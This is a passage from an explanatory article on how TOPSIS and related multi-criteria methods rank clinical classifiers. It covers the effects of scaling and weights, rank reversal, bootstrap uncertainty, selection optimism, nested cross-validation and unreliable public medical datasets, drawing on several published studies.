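Vector normalization and min-max scaling are not the only ways to put the columns on a common scale. Some analysts divide each value by the column's highest value or by its total. With equal weights, the closeness scores are:

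| Scheme | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.58 | B, C, A |
| Divide by highest value | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.56 | B, C, A |
| Divide by total | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | B, C, A |
| Min-max | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.37 | B, A, C |

B ranks first every time. Min-max scaling lifts A above C, as it did with entropy weights.

Roszkowska's experiment in *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* produced much larger movements. It used ten options, four equally weighted criteria and seven schemes. Two of the criteria were better when low, and the schemes handled these either by subtracting the scaled value from 1 or by taking its reciprocal. These are the ranks of three of the options:

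| Scheme | Criteria that are better when low | Option 9 | Option 10 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Subtract | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Vector | Reciprocal | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Highest value | Subtract | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Highest value | Reciprocal | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Min-max | Subtract | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | Subtract | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | Reciprocal | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Option 9 was always first or second, but option 5 ranged from first to ninth. The rank correlations between pairs of schemes ran from 0.479 to 1.000.

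Option 5 has a value of 80 on one criterion, where no other option exceeds 23. On another, where low values are better, it has 50 and no other option exceeds 12. Under vector normalization with subtraction, the gap between best and worst is 0.77 on both criteria, so option 5's strength and weakness nearly cancel out. Using reciprocals instead of subtraction shrinks the second gap to 0.42 and leaves the first unchanged, so the strength outweighs the weakness. Roszkowska writes that reciprocals tend to lower option 5's rank, but the published ranks show the opposite.

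When Roszkowska cut the value of 80 to 40, option 5 fell by one to four places under every scheme, while most other options moved no more than one place. An option with balanced results is much less sensitive to the scaling than one that is excellent on one criterion and very poor on another.

These numbers come from a single table that Roszkowska built to include two columns with extreme values, so they show what can happen but not how often. Accuracy and ROC AUC rarely have such extreme values. Training time can, as in the heart-disease study, and so can the false positive rate, which is 49 times as high for C as for A.

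The paper also suggests choosing the scheme whose ranking agrees best with the others. This favors whichever approach appears most often among the schemes tested. Two of the reciprocal schemes gave identical rankings, so each raised the other's average agreement.

### Changing the weights

*A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection* (Njoku, Abelló and colleagues, 2023) used TOPSIS to choose a classifier's features, or input variables. It used two datasets, one on whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital and one on the credit risk of 1,000 bank customers in Germany. A search program produced 52 sets of features for the first and 19 for the second, none of which dominated another. The six criteria were the number of features, how much the features overlapped, balanced accuracy, F1 and two measures of fairness between men and women.

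They then ranked the feature sets with three kinds of weights. The numbers below are their labels for the top five sets, in order:

| Weights | Diabetes | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4, 8, 3, 9, 10 | 3, 2, 7, 6, 9 |
| Range divided by standard deviation | 4, 3, 8, 9, 5 | 3, 2, 7, 1, 9 |
| Entropy | 9, 12, 5, 14, 23 | 3, 2, 1, 7, 4 |

On the diabetes data, switching from equal weights to entropy weights changed the winner and left only one of the original top five sets in the top five. The agreement between the first two rows is weak evidence that the rankings are stable, because the weights were similar. Equal weighting gives each criterion 17% of the weight, and dividing the range by the standard deviation gave each between 14% and 20%.

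On the credit data, the same set ranked first every time. It had the best value among the 19 sets on four of the six criteria, including the number of features and their overlap, so few weightings could have ranked another set first.

Three sets of weights are a small sample. A more thorough check, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, draws thousands of sets of weights at random and counts how often each option ranks first. For A, B and C with only precision and recall as criteria, the shares follow from the earlier thresholds of 24% and 56% for recall's weight. If every recall weight from 0% to 100% is equally likely, A ranks first in 24% of draws, B in 32% and C in 44%.

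Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, got a far more decisive result. They compared nine neural networks that sort images of single cervical cells into five types. Three of their eight metrics measured classification: accuracy, ROC AUC and an F1 averaged over the five types. The other five, such as the Brier score, measured how far one could trust the predicted probabilities. They scaled each metric from 0 to 1 with min-max scaling and averaged the eight, a simpler method than TOPSIS. Then they repeated the ranking with 5,000 random sets of weights:

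| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Same network in first place | about 93.7% |
| Same two networks in the top two | 96.8% |
| Most common top three | 45.0% |
| Most common top four | 66.6% |

The winner, Swin-Tiny, was best or tied for best on seven of the eight metrics, to the three decimals published. Third place was much less certain because the networks ViT-Tiny and DenseNet121 scored almost the same under equal weights (0.787 and 0.781). They often swapped places, which changed the top three but not the top four.

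Albzour and Lam also removed one metric at a time. The top two stayed the same in all eight trials, while third place changed in four.

They wanted to know how many networks to combine by averaging their predictions, and they treat the 96.8% as evidence for combining two. But the random draws ranked only the nine single networks. The result shows that the same two usually ranked highest, not that a pair works better than one network or three.

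Random weights are not neutral either. Accuracy and F1 were almost identical in this study because the five cell types were equally common, yet together they received a quarter of the weight on average. Weights that no clinician would accept were also as likely to be drawn as sensible ones. C's 44% is therefore not the probability that C is the best choice. If the team's clinicians agreed that recall should have between 60% and 80% of the weight, C would win every draw in that range.

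### Using another ranking method

Kou and colleagues ranked their 17 classifiers with five methods. Besides TOPSIS and VIKOR, they used grey relational analysis, which scores each option by how close it is to the ideal on each criterion, and PROMETHEE II and ELECTRE III, which compare the options in pairs. They applied all five methods to results from a dataset on gamma-ray telescope images, results from US census data, and averages over 11 datasets. The methods agreed on the exact rank of only three classifiers on the telescope data and of none on the other two sets of results.

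Three classifiers shared the first places on the averaged results:

| | TOPSIS | Grey relational | VIKOR | PROMETHEE II | ELECTRE III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 (decision tree) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bayesian network | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PART (rule learner) | 9 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

PART had the best average accuracy, but it took about 10 seconds to train, while 15 of the other 16 classifiers took less than 2.5. TOPSIS and VIKOR scores depend on the size of that gap. Judging by its published scores, PROMETHEE II counted only how many other classifiers each one beat on each metric, so PART's penalty for being much slower was the same as if it had been slightly slower.

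Exact agreement on ranks is a strict test, though. Each method's average rank correlation with the other four was between 0.78 and 0.89 on these results, and as high as 0.97 on the telescope data. The methods broadly agreed about which classifiers were good or poor, but disagreed about which one a hospital should choose.

To reconcile the methods, the team first ranks the classifiers with each one. It then weights each method in proportion to its average rank correlation with the others. Finally, it puts the five methods' scores in a new table, with one column per method, and applies all five methods again to that table. After this, the methods agree on the ranks of 11 classifiers on the telescope data and 10 on each of the other two sets of results. All five now rank the Bayesian network first on the averaged results.

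The change in input made most of this agreement almost inevitable. The first table had ten conflicting metrics, while the second had five columns that mostly rose and fell together, and any reasonable method will rank such a table in much the same way. The weighting changed little, because the weights were all between 0.18 and 0.21. Every method therefore counted for about a fifth, and the procedure hardly penalized those whose rankings differed from the rest. The new agreement is no reason to think that the Bayesian network is better than C4.5, which TOPSIS and VIKOR originally ranked higher.

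Kavya, Christopher and Panda (2022), in *ScaPMI*, tried a different route to agreement. They tested seven classifiers on five medical datasets, recorded ten metrics, and ranked the classifiers first with equal weights and then with weights based on each metric's importance in medicine. Recall got the most weight and log loss, a measure of the predicted probabilities, got the least. Three of their five methods gave these winners:

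| Dataset | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Liver disorders | Random forest | Random forest |
| Heart disease | Naïve Bayes | Naïve Bayes |
| Hepatitis | Random forest | Logistic regression |
| Breast cancer | Linear model (TOPSIS, VIKOR) or random forest (PROMETHEE) | Random forest |

Kavya and colleagues conclude that correct weights lead most methods to similar rankings. The evidence for this is weak because TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE already agreed on four of the five winners with equal weights. On the hepatitis data, all three methods agreed on the winner under both sets of weights, but the winner changed when the weights did. This suggests that the weights matter more than the choice among these methods.

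A fourth method, a weighted sum, matched the other three on four datasets once the importance weights were applied. The fifth, a weighted product, often disagreed because of a flaw in the method. It multiplies the metrics, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. On the breast cancer data, the random forest had a false positive rate of 0, the best possible result, so its weighted product was also 0.

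Even the last step of combining scores can change the winner. In the COVID-19 cough study, averaging the TOPSIS scores gave a different winner from voting.

### Adding or removing a candidate

Suppose someone again adds the useless classifier that flags everyone, this time with equal weights and vector normalization. The closeness scores change as follows:

| | A | B | C | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
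| Three candidates | 0.418 | 0.654 | 0.582 | – |
| Four candidates | 0.645 | 0.774 | 0.642 | 0.355 |

B stays first, but A, which had been well behind C, now ranks slightly above it. This is called rank reversal, in which two options change order because a third was added or removed, even though their own results are the same.

The ranking changes because TOPSIS takes its best and worst points from the candidates in the table. With three candidates, C had the worst accuracy and specificity, so neither metric added to its distance from the worst point. The new model is far worse on both, so all three original candidates are now far from the worst point, and A is the furthest. Ignoring the equal weights, which cancel out, A's distance from the worst point rises from 0.53 to 1.11, while C's rises only from 0.74 to 0.96. The new model's perfect recall also raises the divisor that vector normalization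 uses for the recall column from 1.09 to 1.48, which makes A's poor recall count for less.

Entropy weights make the problem worse because they also depend on the table. They ranked C first, B second and A last. If the team drops A and recalculates everything, recall's weight falls from 71% to 16% and precision's rises from 29% to 82%, because B and C have fairly similar recalls (0.60 and 0.90) but very different precisions (0.40 and 0.16). B then beats C by 0.91 to 0.09, so removing the last-placed model reverses the order of the top two.

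A developer could exploit this to promote one model by choosing which weak models to include. It can also happen unintentionally, since many studies add a simple baseline for comparison.

The team could avoid this problem by fixing the reference points before seeing the results. All four metrics run from 0 to 1, so the team could use 0 as the worst value and 1 as the best for each, leave the values unscaled and keep the weights equal. Each classifier's score then depends only on its own metrics, so adding or removing other models can't change it. A gets 0.59, B gets 0.68 and C gets 0.64.

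Some analysts instead add fictitious options with extreme values to the table, which *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* describes as helpful with min-max scaling. As long as no real candidate is more extreme, the highest and lowest values in each column don't change. The technique doesn't fully protect vector normalization, because every new row still adds to the sum of squares.

Using fixed points requires the team to choose where each scale starts. Hardly any usable classifier for a rare disease has a specificity near 0, so a scale from 0 to 1 makes the real differences in specificity look tiny. If the team decides that 0.90 is the worst tolerable value for both accuracy and specificity and starts those two scales there, the scores become 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.36 for C, and C drops from second to last. The ranking no longer depends on which other models are in the table, but it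 depends heavily on where the scales start, so the team needs a clinical reason for that choice. It also has to fix the weights in advance, because entropy weights would make the ranking depend on the other candidates again.

### Testing on different patients

Rankings can also change because the test results come from a sample of patients, and another sample would give somewhat different numbers. In a 2026 study that compared 24 models on pancreatitis, the confidence intervals for the ROC AUCs of the top two were 0.848–0.945 and 0.841–0.932. Each interval is more than 0.09 wide, but their midpoints are only 0.01 apart, so the order of these two models could easily be due to chance.

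However, overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. If both models are tested on the same patients, an unusually difficult sample lowers both results, so the difference between them can be more certain than either result alone. The team should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

For rare diseases, most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of ill patients. With equal weights, B ranks first after finding 120 of the 200 ill patients. If it had found only 108, with everything else unchanged, C would have ranked first, by 0.584 to 0.580. B's count would typically vary by about seven from one group of 200 ill patients to another, and it would fall short by 12 or more in roughly one test in twenty.

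That calculation varies only one number, while bootstrapping varies them all together. The team draws 10,000 patients at random from its test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all three classifiers' predictions for each patient drawn, then recalculates the metrics, any weights that depend on them, and the ranking. After repeating this a few thousand times, the team can report how often each classifier came first, or the range of ranks each one held in 95% of the repetitions.

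If patients have several images each, the team should resample whole patients, because images of the same person resemble one another. Bootstrapping the test set also leaves out the variation that comes from training the models on different data. To include it, the developers would have to repeat the training on different data. Even then, the winner's score would tend to be a little too high because it is the highest of several, which is a separate problem from rank stability.

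A ranking can withstand changes in the weights and still be uncertain. Albzour and Lam found that their pair of networks ranked first in 96.8% of random weightings. But when they compared the pair with the best single network on all eight metrics, no difference was significant after correcting for the number of tests (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.168).

Pacheco and Krohling (2016), in *Ranking of classification algorithms in terms of mean-standard deviation using A-TOPSIS*, account for variation between runs when ranking algorithms. Their method, A-TOPSIS, uses one table of each algorithm's average accuracy over repeated runs on several benchmark datasets and another of the standard deviations, where lower is better. Each dataset is a criterion. The method applies TOPSIS to each table, then combines each algorithm's two closeness scores in a third round of TOPSIS, with one weight for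 the averages and one for the standard deviations.

In one example, they ranked four classifiers and three ways of combining them on 12 datasets. They had run k-nearest neighbours only once, so they entered its standard deviation as 0:

| Weight of average, standard deviation | k-nearest neighbours | First place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3rd of 7 | Choquet integral |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 7th of 7 | Choquet integral |
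| 0.7, 0.3 | 7th of 7 | Choquet integral |

The Choquet integral, one of the methods for combining the classifiers, ranked first with every set of weights. But k-nearest neighbours fell from third to last when the weight of the standard deviation dropped from 0.5 to 0.4. Its apparent consistency had made up for poor results. On a wine dataset, for example, it was 68% accurate, while every other option was at least 91% accurate.

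A-TOPSIS counts variation against an algorithm, which is reasonable if a hospital wants a model that gives similar results each time someone retrains it. But the method doesn't measure how certain the ranking is. A standard deviation of 0 over repeated runs doesn't show how the results would change with other patients.

Pacheco and Krohling consider it an advantage that their method ranks every algorithm, which statistical tests can't do. When they left out k-nearest neighbours and compared the remaining six options in pairs, the tests found a difference in 7 of the 15 pairs. Only two of those differences would remain after a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons. The tests support the Choquet integral's first place over some of its rivals, but much of the order below it could be due to chance, which a complete ranking doesn't show.

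### Stable rankings can still be wrong

If the team ranked its three candidates on accuracy alone, A would beat C by 98% to 90%. That ranking would be extremely stable because a single criterion has no weights to change, no rescaling would alter the order, and a gap that large on 10,000 patients is far beyond chance. Yet it would place A above C even though A misses nine in ten of the patients who are ill.

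The credit data of Njoku and colleagues contain a similar case. The feature set that won under all three weightings had only one feature, how long the customer had been in a job, and its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. Its F1 of 0.8235 is what a classifier would get by labelling all 1,000 customers good risks, since 700 of them were. The model probably did almost the same, and treating nearly everyone alike also helps explain its excellent fairness scores. It won because most of the criteria measured simplicity or equal treatment, and only two measured whether the predictions were right.

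Methods that rank from the same table can agree even when the table contains a mistake. *ScaPMI* gave recall the most weight because missing an ill patient is usually worse than a false alarm. But the recall values in its table equal the accuracies in 34 of the 35 rows. The software seems to have averaged the recall for ill and healthy patients in proportion to their numbers, which gives accuracy. On the liver data, for instance, the neural network flagged every patient as ill, so its recall was 1, but the table lists 0.75. TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE agreed on the winner for all five datasets, but they had in effect given the most weight to accuracy, which Kavya and colleagues had not meant to favor.

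But instability is sometimes harmless. If two models swap places from one bootstrap draw to the next because they are almost equally good, the hospital loses little by installing either. The team can check this by comparing the models' net benefit at the lowest risk of disease at which its clinicians would act. At 7%, B and C are equally good, so their order doesn't matter. At 20%, replacing B with C would be as bad as losing 140 true positives per 10,000 patients, so a ranking method that can't reliably tell them apart is of no use to the team.

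## Does multi-criteria ranking reduce selection bias?

Some researchers use TOPSIS because they consider choosing a classifier by one metric biased. "Bias" here can mean three different problems. Analysts may pick the metric after seeing which model it makes look best. The metrics may rank models highly that do well on the majority class but miss the patients who are ill. The third problem, selection optimism, remains even if the team fixes a sensible metric in advance. The winning model's test result usually exaggerates how good the model is, because the model that comes first has often been lucky with the test patients.

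### Choosing the procedure after seeing the results

Fixing either a single metric or a ranking procedure before testing stops a team from switching later to whichever metric suits its favorite model. In *Construction of prognostic models for colorectal cancer*, the researchers specified in advance a composite score that combined how well each model separated patients, its balance-adjusted accuracy and its sensitivity. They also kept a locked test set for the final evaluation.

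But a protocol that names one metric has few other details to fix, and TOPSIS has many. Suppose the team comparing A, B and C considers only accuracy, precision, recall and either specificity or the false positive rate. It can form 18 different sets of two or more criteria. There are also four sources of weights (equal, entropy, CRITIC and MEREC) and four ways to scale the columns, which makes 18 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of TOPSIS. Many of them give the same order, but the team could still find a respectable argument for any of the three candidates:

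| Winner | Criteria | Weights | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy, precision, specificity | Any | False alarms are expensive |
| B | Accuracy, precision, recall, specificity | Equal | No metric gets special treatment |
| C | Accuracy, precision, recall, specificity | Entropy | Nobody's opinion affects the weights |

An analyst using a single metric could also get any of these winners by choosing precision, F1 or recall. Combining metrics therefore doesn't prevent an analyst from choosing the winner, and it may make that choice harder for readers to notice.

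Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices can matter by reanalyzing a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 datasets. They varied which datasets to include (nine options), the metric (two), how to fill in missing results (four) and how to combine results across datasets (four), for a total of 288 combinations.

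Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one combination, and four more reached second place. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, ranked as high as third even though it uses no information about the individual patient. The rankings still showed some consistency, since a model using only clinical variables came first or second in about half of the combinations. But an analyst who wanted to promote a particular method could have found a favorable combination without trying all 288. Nießl and colleagues started from the original settings and changed one choice at a time, keeping whichever option helped the method most. Eleven of the methods needed at most two changes to reach the best rank this search found for them.

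In the study by Nießl and colleagues, the choice of metric and datasets affected the rankings most. They used one metric at a time, so their results don't show what merging the two metrics would have done. Merging would have removed the choice between the metrics, but the analyst would then have had to choose weights and a scale.

Fixing the metric doesn't remove all of an analyst's freedom either. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. Without any manipulation, a histogram of the values should be fairly smooth. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" when its AUC passes one of these thresholds.

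They list ways researchers can produce such results, including removing patients who are hard to fit, trying several random splits of the data, or fitting hundreds of models and reporting the best. The same pattern appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, so editors' preference for impressive results is unlikely to be the whole explanation. TOPSIS wouldn't prevent any of these practices, because they change the metrics before anyone enters them in the decision matrix.

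### How many criteria reward each kind of model

Combining metrics is supposed to stop the majority class from dominating the choice, as it does when a team ranks by accuracy. Whether it succeeds depends on the criteria. A leads on accuracy, precision and specificity, and C leads on recall, balanced accuracy and negative predictive value. The next table uses different mixtures of these six metrics, with equal weights and min-max scaling:

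| Criteria | A is best on | C is best on | Closeness of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, precision, specificity | 3 | 0 | 1.00, 0.81, 0.00 |
| Accuracy, precision, specificity, recall | 3 | 1 | 0.63, 0.75, 0.37 |
| Precision, specificity, recall, negative predictive value | 2 | 2 | 0.50, 0.69, 0.50 |
| Specificity, recall, negative predictive value, balanced accuracy | 1 | 3 | 0.37, 0.69, 0.63 |
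| Recall, negative predictive value, balanced accuracy | 0 | 3 | 0.00, 0.64, 1.00 |

For A and C, only the number of criteria matters, because min-max scaling turns all their values into 1s and 0s. If A is best and C worst on a criteria, and the reverse holds on b criteria, then A's distance from the worst point is √a and its distance from the best point is √b:

closeness of A = √a / (√a + √b)

A misses 180 of the 200 ill patients in every row, but its score runs from 0 to 1. A team that adds accuracy to a table that already has specificity may think it is making the comparison more balanced, but at 2% prevalence it is mostly giving more weight to healthy patients. (Other scaling methods change how much each column counts, but the choice of criteria still matters.)

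### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose ten models all have a true recall of 0.80, and a team tests them on 50 patients with the disease. On average, each model finds 40 of the 50, but luck will make some find more and others fewer. The standard error of each recall is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring model should show a recall of about 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.057 = 0.89. An exact calculation with whole patients gives 0.88, or 44 out of 50. The team would overstate recall by eight percentage points, even though it tested every model correctly.

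The excess grows with the number of models and shrinks as the number of ill patients rises. These figures use the normal approximation:

| Patients with the disease | Best of 2 models | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Only the ill patients count here, so a test set of thousands can still give a very optimistic recall if the disease is rare.

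The calculation assumes that the models make their errors independently. In practice, they are all tested on the same patients and tend to misclassify the same difficult ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess falls from about 0.09 to about 0.06. Real models also differ in quality, and a clearly better one will usually come first without luck.

Adding more metrics from the same patients doesn't solve the problem, because one piece of luck can affect many metrics. Suppose the test set also includes 2,450 healthy patients, and a model raises 100 false alarms. Finding 44 ill patients instead of 40 changes its results as follows:

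| | 40 of 50 found | 44 of 50 found |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.286 | 0.306 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.958 |

TOPSIS would treat these as five advantages, but they all come from the same four patients.

Combining metrics can spread the optimism across them. Specificity depends on the healthy patients, so chance may inflate a model's recall without inflating its specificity. If a team ranked the ten models on the average of two metrics with equally large, independent errors, the winner's expected excess would be about 0.06 on each metric rather than 0.09 on one. Choosing by a combined score may therefore exaggerate recall less than choosing by recall alone, although the combined score itself is still too high.

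### Small differences in medical imaging

Medical imaging papers often rank one method above another by a margin that could easily be due to chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, 126 of them on classification. More than 80% claimed that the new method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers supported this claim with a significance test. The median difference in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images.

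On 500 images, a 0.01 difference in accuracy is five images. Suppose one classifier alone is right on 30 images and the other alone is right on 25. If neither had seemed better beforehand, the probability that the lower-scoring classifier is at least as good would be about 25%. With eight times as many images and the same proportions, the counts would be 240 and 200, and the probability would fall to about 3%. This fits Christodoulou and colleagues' finding that a 0.01 gain in accuracy needs a test set at least eight times the median size.

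They estimated that this probability was above 5% in 86% of the published classification papers and above 30% in 58%. That doesn't mean that 86% of the claims are false. They used a private dataset to estimate how often two models are right about the same images, because papers rarely report it. The result held when they used higher and lower estimates.

The calculation compares only the two top-ranked methods in each paper. It doesn't include models that the researchers tried on the test set but didn't report, which would make the winner's lead even less trustworthy.

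### Nested cross-validation and fresh patients

Cross-validation divides the patients into groups, trains a model on all but one group, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every group has been left out once. This uses scarce data efficiently, but if a team compares many models this way and reports the best model's score, that score overstates how well the model would perform on new patients.

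*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows how this happens when developers tune a model's settings. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets and adjusted a classifier's settings to reduce its cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but after 30 to 40 steps the average error on new data began to rise because the tuning was fitting the settings to quirks of the sample.

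They then cross-validated the classifier on 13 standard datasets in two ways. They tuned it once on all the data beforehand, and separately they retuned it in each round without that round's test group. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error on every dataset. On a breast cancer dataset, for example, the error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%.

The optimism can also change the ranking, because it isn't the same for every model. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the tuning for every split of the data, three classifiers performed about equally well, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then used a common shortcut for only the first classifier, tuning it on a few splits and reusing the settings for the rest. Its average rank improved to 1.23, and it appeared significantly better than the others. When they used the shortcut for all three, the same classifier still gained most. A team therefore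 can't assume the ranking is right just because it tuned every model the same way.

The remedy is to treat selection as part of training. For a TOPSIS ranking, nested cross-validation would work like this:

1. Split the patients into five groups and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four, train and tune every candidate, cross-validate them, and calculate the metrics, weights and closeness scores.
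3. Train the top-ranked model on those four groups and test it on the group set aside.
4. Repeat this with each of the other groups set aside in turn, and combine the results.

The group set aside has no influence on which model wins, so it can't make the winner look better than it is. Different rounds may have different winners. That is acceptable because the result estimates how well the whole procedure works rather than how good one model is. The team then runs the procedure once more on all the patients to get the model it will install. With only 50 ill patients, each group has ten, so the estimate will be imprecise.

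A fresh test set is simpler. The team chooses its model, stops making changes, and tests the model once on patients whose data played no part in the choice. In the ten-model example, the winner's expected recall on new patients is 0.80. If the fresh set includes 50 ill patients, the measured recall will usually be between 0.69 and 0.91. This estimate is still uncertain, but it is no longer biased upwards. If the team dislikes the result and chooses another model, the set is no longer fresh.

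*A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality in Critically Ill Ischemic Stroke Patients* compared six models, and the best four had ROC AUCs between 0.839 and 0.846 on the test set. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had the highest, and then tested it on patients from another source. The 0.846 may be slightly optimistic, but the result on the outside patients played no part in the choice. Many teams never validate their models on outside data. In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models*, which covers the diagnosis of appendicitis in children, only three of the ten studies that the reviewers formally appraised reported doing so.

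### The rheumatoid arthritis study

In *A Pathway-Driven Computational Drug Discovery Framework Integrating Machine Learning and Virtual Screening* (October 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues used TOPSIS together with an outside dataset in their search for natural compounds that might treat rheumatoid arthritis. They trained classifiers to distinguish patients from healthy people by the activity of ten biological pathways, then used the chosen classifier to help decide which pathway to target.

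Researchers used 1,498 samples from 15 datasets for development and kept a sixteenth dataset, with 51 patients and 50 healthy people, for external validation. They ranked 16 models on eight metrics, once on internal validation data and once on the external dataset. They then chose the model that appeared in the top three of both rankings, CAT+ET, which combines CatBoost and Extra-Trees.

Sun and colleagues call this strategy predefined, which should limit the freedom to choose afterwards. However, their methods section gives neither the weights nor the scaling, so readers can't check the ranking. Their table of datasets also lists each one's role in the "revised analysis", which suggests the team had seen results from an earlier version.

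Requiring a model to do well on both datasets makes it unlikely that the winner will suit one group of patients but fail on another, which a hospital would want to avoid. But the requirement is weaker than it sounds, because even if the two rankings of 16 models were completely unrelated, their top threes would share at least one model 49% of the time.

The drawback is that the external dataset no longer gives an unbiased test. Sun and colleagues correctly say that they excluded it from pathway selection, training and tuning. But they used it to choose the model, and they chose CAT+ET partly because its external results were better than most of the other models'. Its external ROC AUC of 0.610 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

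The size of the excess is hard to judge, but it may be small because the 16 models share many components and probably make similar errors. The published confidence interval, 0.496 to 0.720, doesn't account for the excess, because the team resampled the patients only for the model it had already chosen. Even without correction, the interval includes 0.5, the value for random guessing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't generalize well and call it exploratory.

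The internal results may also be optimistic because the team chose the ten pathways using all the development data. The published metrics are consistent with an internal validation set of 450 samples, 30% of the development total. If those samples came from the development data, as seems likely, the team had already used them to choose the pathways. This would resemble Cawley and Talbot's example of tuning on all the data before cross-validating.

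The study also shows how a table of criteria can favor the majority class. Here the majority were the patients, who made up 80% of the development samples. Recall, precision, F1 and PR AUC all focus on the positive class, and accuracy on the internal data depends mostly on it too. Only specificity and negative predictive value focus on healthy people. The next table compares CAT+ET with a useless classifier that calls everyone ill:

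| | CAT+ET, internal | Everyone ill, internal | CAT+ET, external | Everyone ill, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.966 | 1 | 0.882 | 1 |
| Specificity | 0.304 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.844 | 0.796 | 0.517 | 0.505 |
| F1 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.671 |
| Accuracy | 0.831 | 0.796 | 0.525 | 0.505 |

On the external data, CAT+ET classified 42 of the 50 healthy people as ill. It classified only two more people correctly than the useless classifier, which had a higher F1. The number of criteria may not have decided the ranking, because each criterion's influence also depends on the scaling and on how much the models differ. But using eight metrics didn't prevent the team from selecting a model that identifies very few healthy people.

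Sun and colleagues could have avoided the problem with the external data by holding out two datasets from the start. They could have used one of the development datasets, which has 84 patients and 77 healthy people, to choose the model and kept the sixteenth dataset for a single final test.

The same difficulty can arise without TOPSIS. *Development and multicenter validation of a predictive model for malignant pleural effusion recurrence* compares eight models on two external groups of patients. XGBoost had the highest ROC AUC in one group and k-nearest neighbours in the other. The researchers chose elastic net because it did well in both. This is a sensible way to choose, but they would need a third group to find out how well the chosen model performs.

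### The missing comparison

The most direct evidence for TOPSIS would be a study showing that the models it selects do better on new patients than models selected by a single metric. A PubMed search covering 2025 onwards found no such study. Sun and colleagues' study can't provide this evidence because it follows up only the model TOPSIS selected and has no new patients left to test it on.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could take 100 medical datasets and split the patients in each into training, selection and final test sets. They would train the same ten or more models on every dataset. Using only the selection set, they would choose one model by TOPSIS with equal weights, one by TOPSIS with entropy weights, and others by ROC AUC, the Brier score, F1 and net benefit. They would have to fix all the details of each method beforehand.

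They would then compare the chosen models on the final patients, using a measure that must reflect clinical value, such as net benefit at a risk threshold that clinicians set for each disease. Using the closeness score instead would favor TOPSIS. Net benefit would similarly favor the model chosen by net benefit, so the fairest comparison is between TOPSIS and the other metrics. The researchers should also report how far each chosen model's score drops between the selection patients and the final ones, which would measure selection optimism directly.

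The two methods will often choose the same model, and datasets where they do can't show which method is better. If TOPSIS and ROC AUC disagreed on 40 of the 100 datasets, the TOPSIS choice would have to do better on at least 27 of the 40 for a two-sided sign test to be significant at the 5% level. A narrower result would suggest that any difference between the methods is small, and the team might then prefer the method that is easier to explain.

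### Datasets of doubtful origin

All of these safeguards assume that the data describe real patients. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where users share data and compete to build models. They checked both against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic.

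Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from these datasets. Three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one.

According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the datasets contain thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical data. A team can remove the duplicates so that no record is in both the training and the test data, but it can't establish where the remaining records came from. Nested cross-validation doesn't help, because every fold comes from the same file. TOPSIS doesn't help either, because it would still produce a ranking if all the patients were invented.

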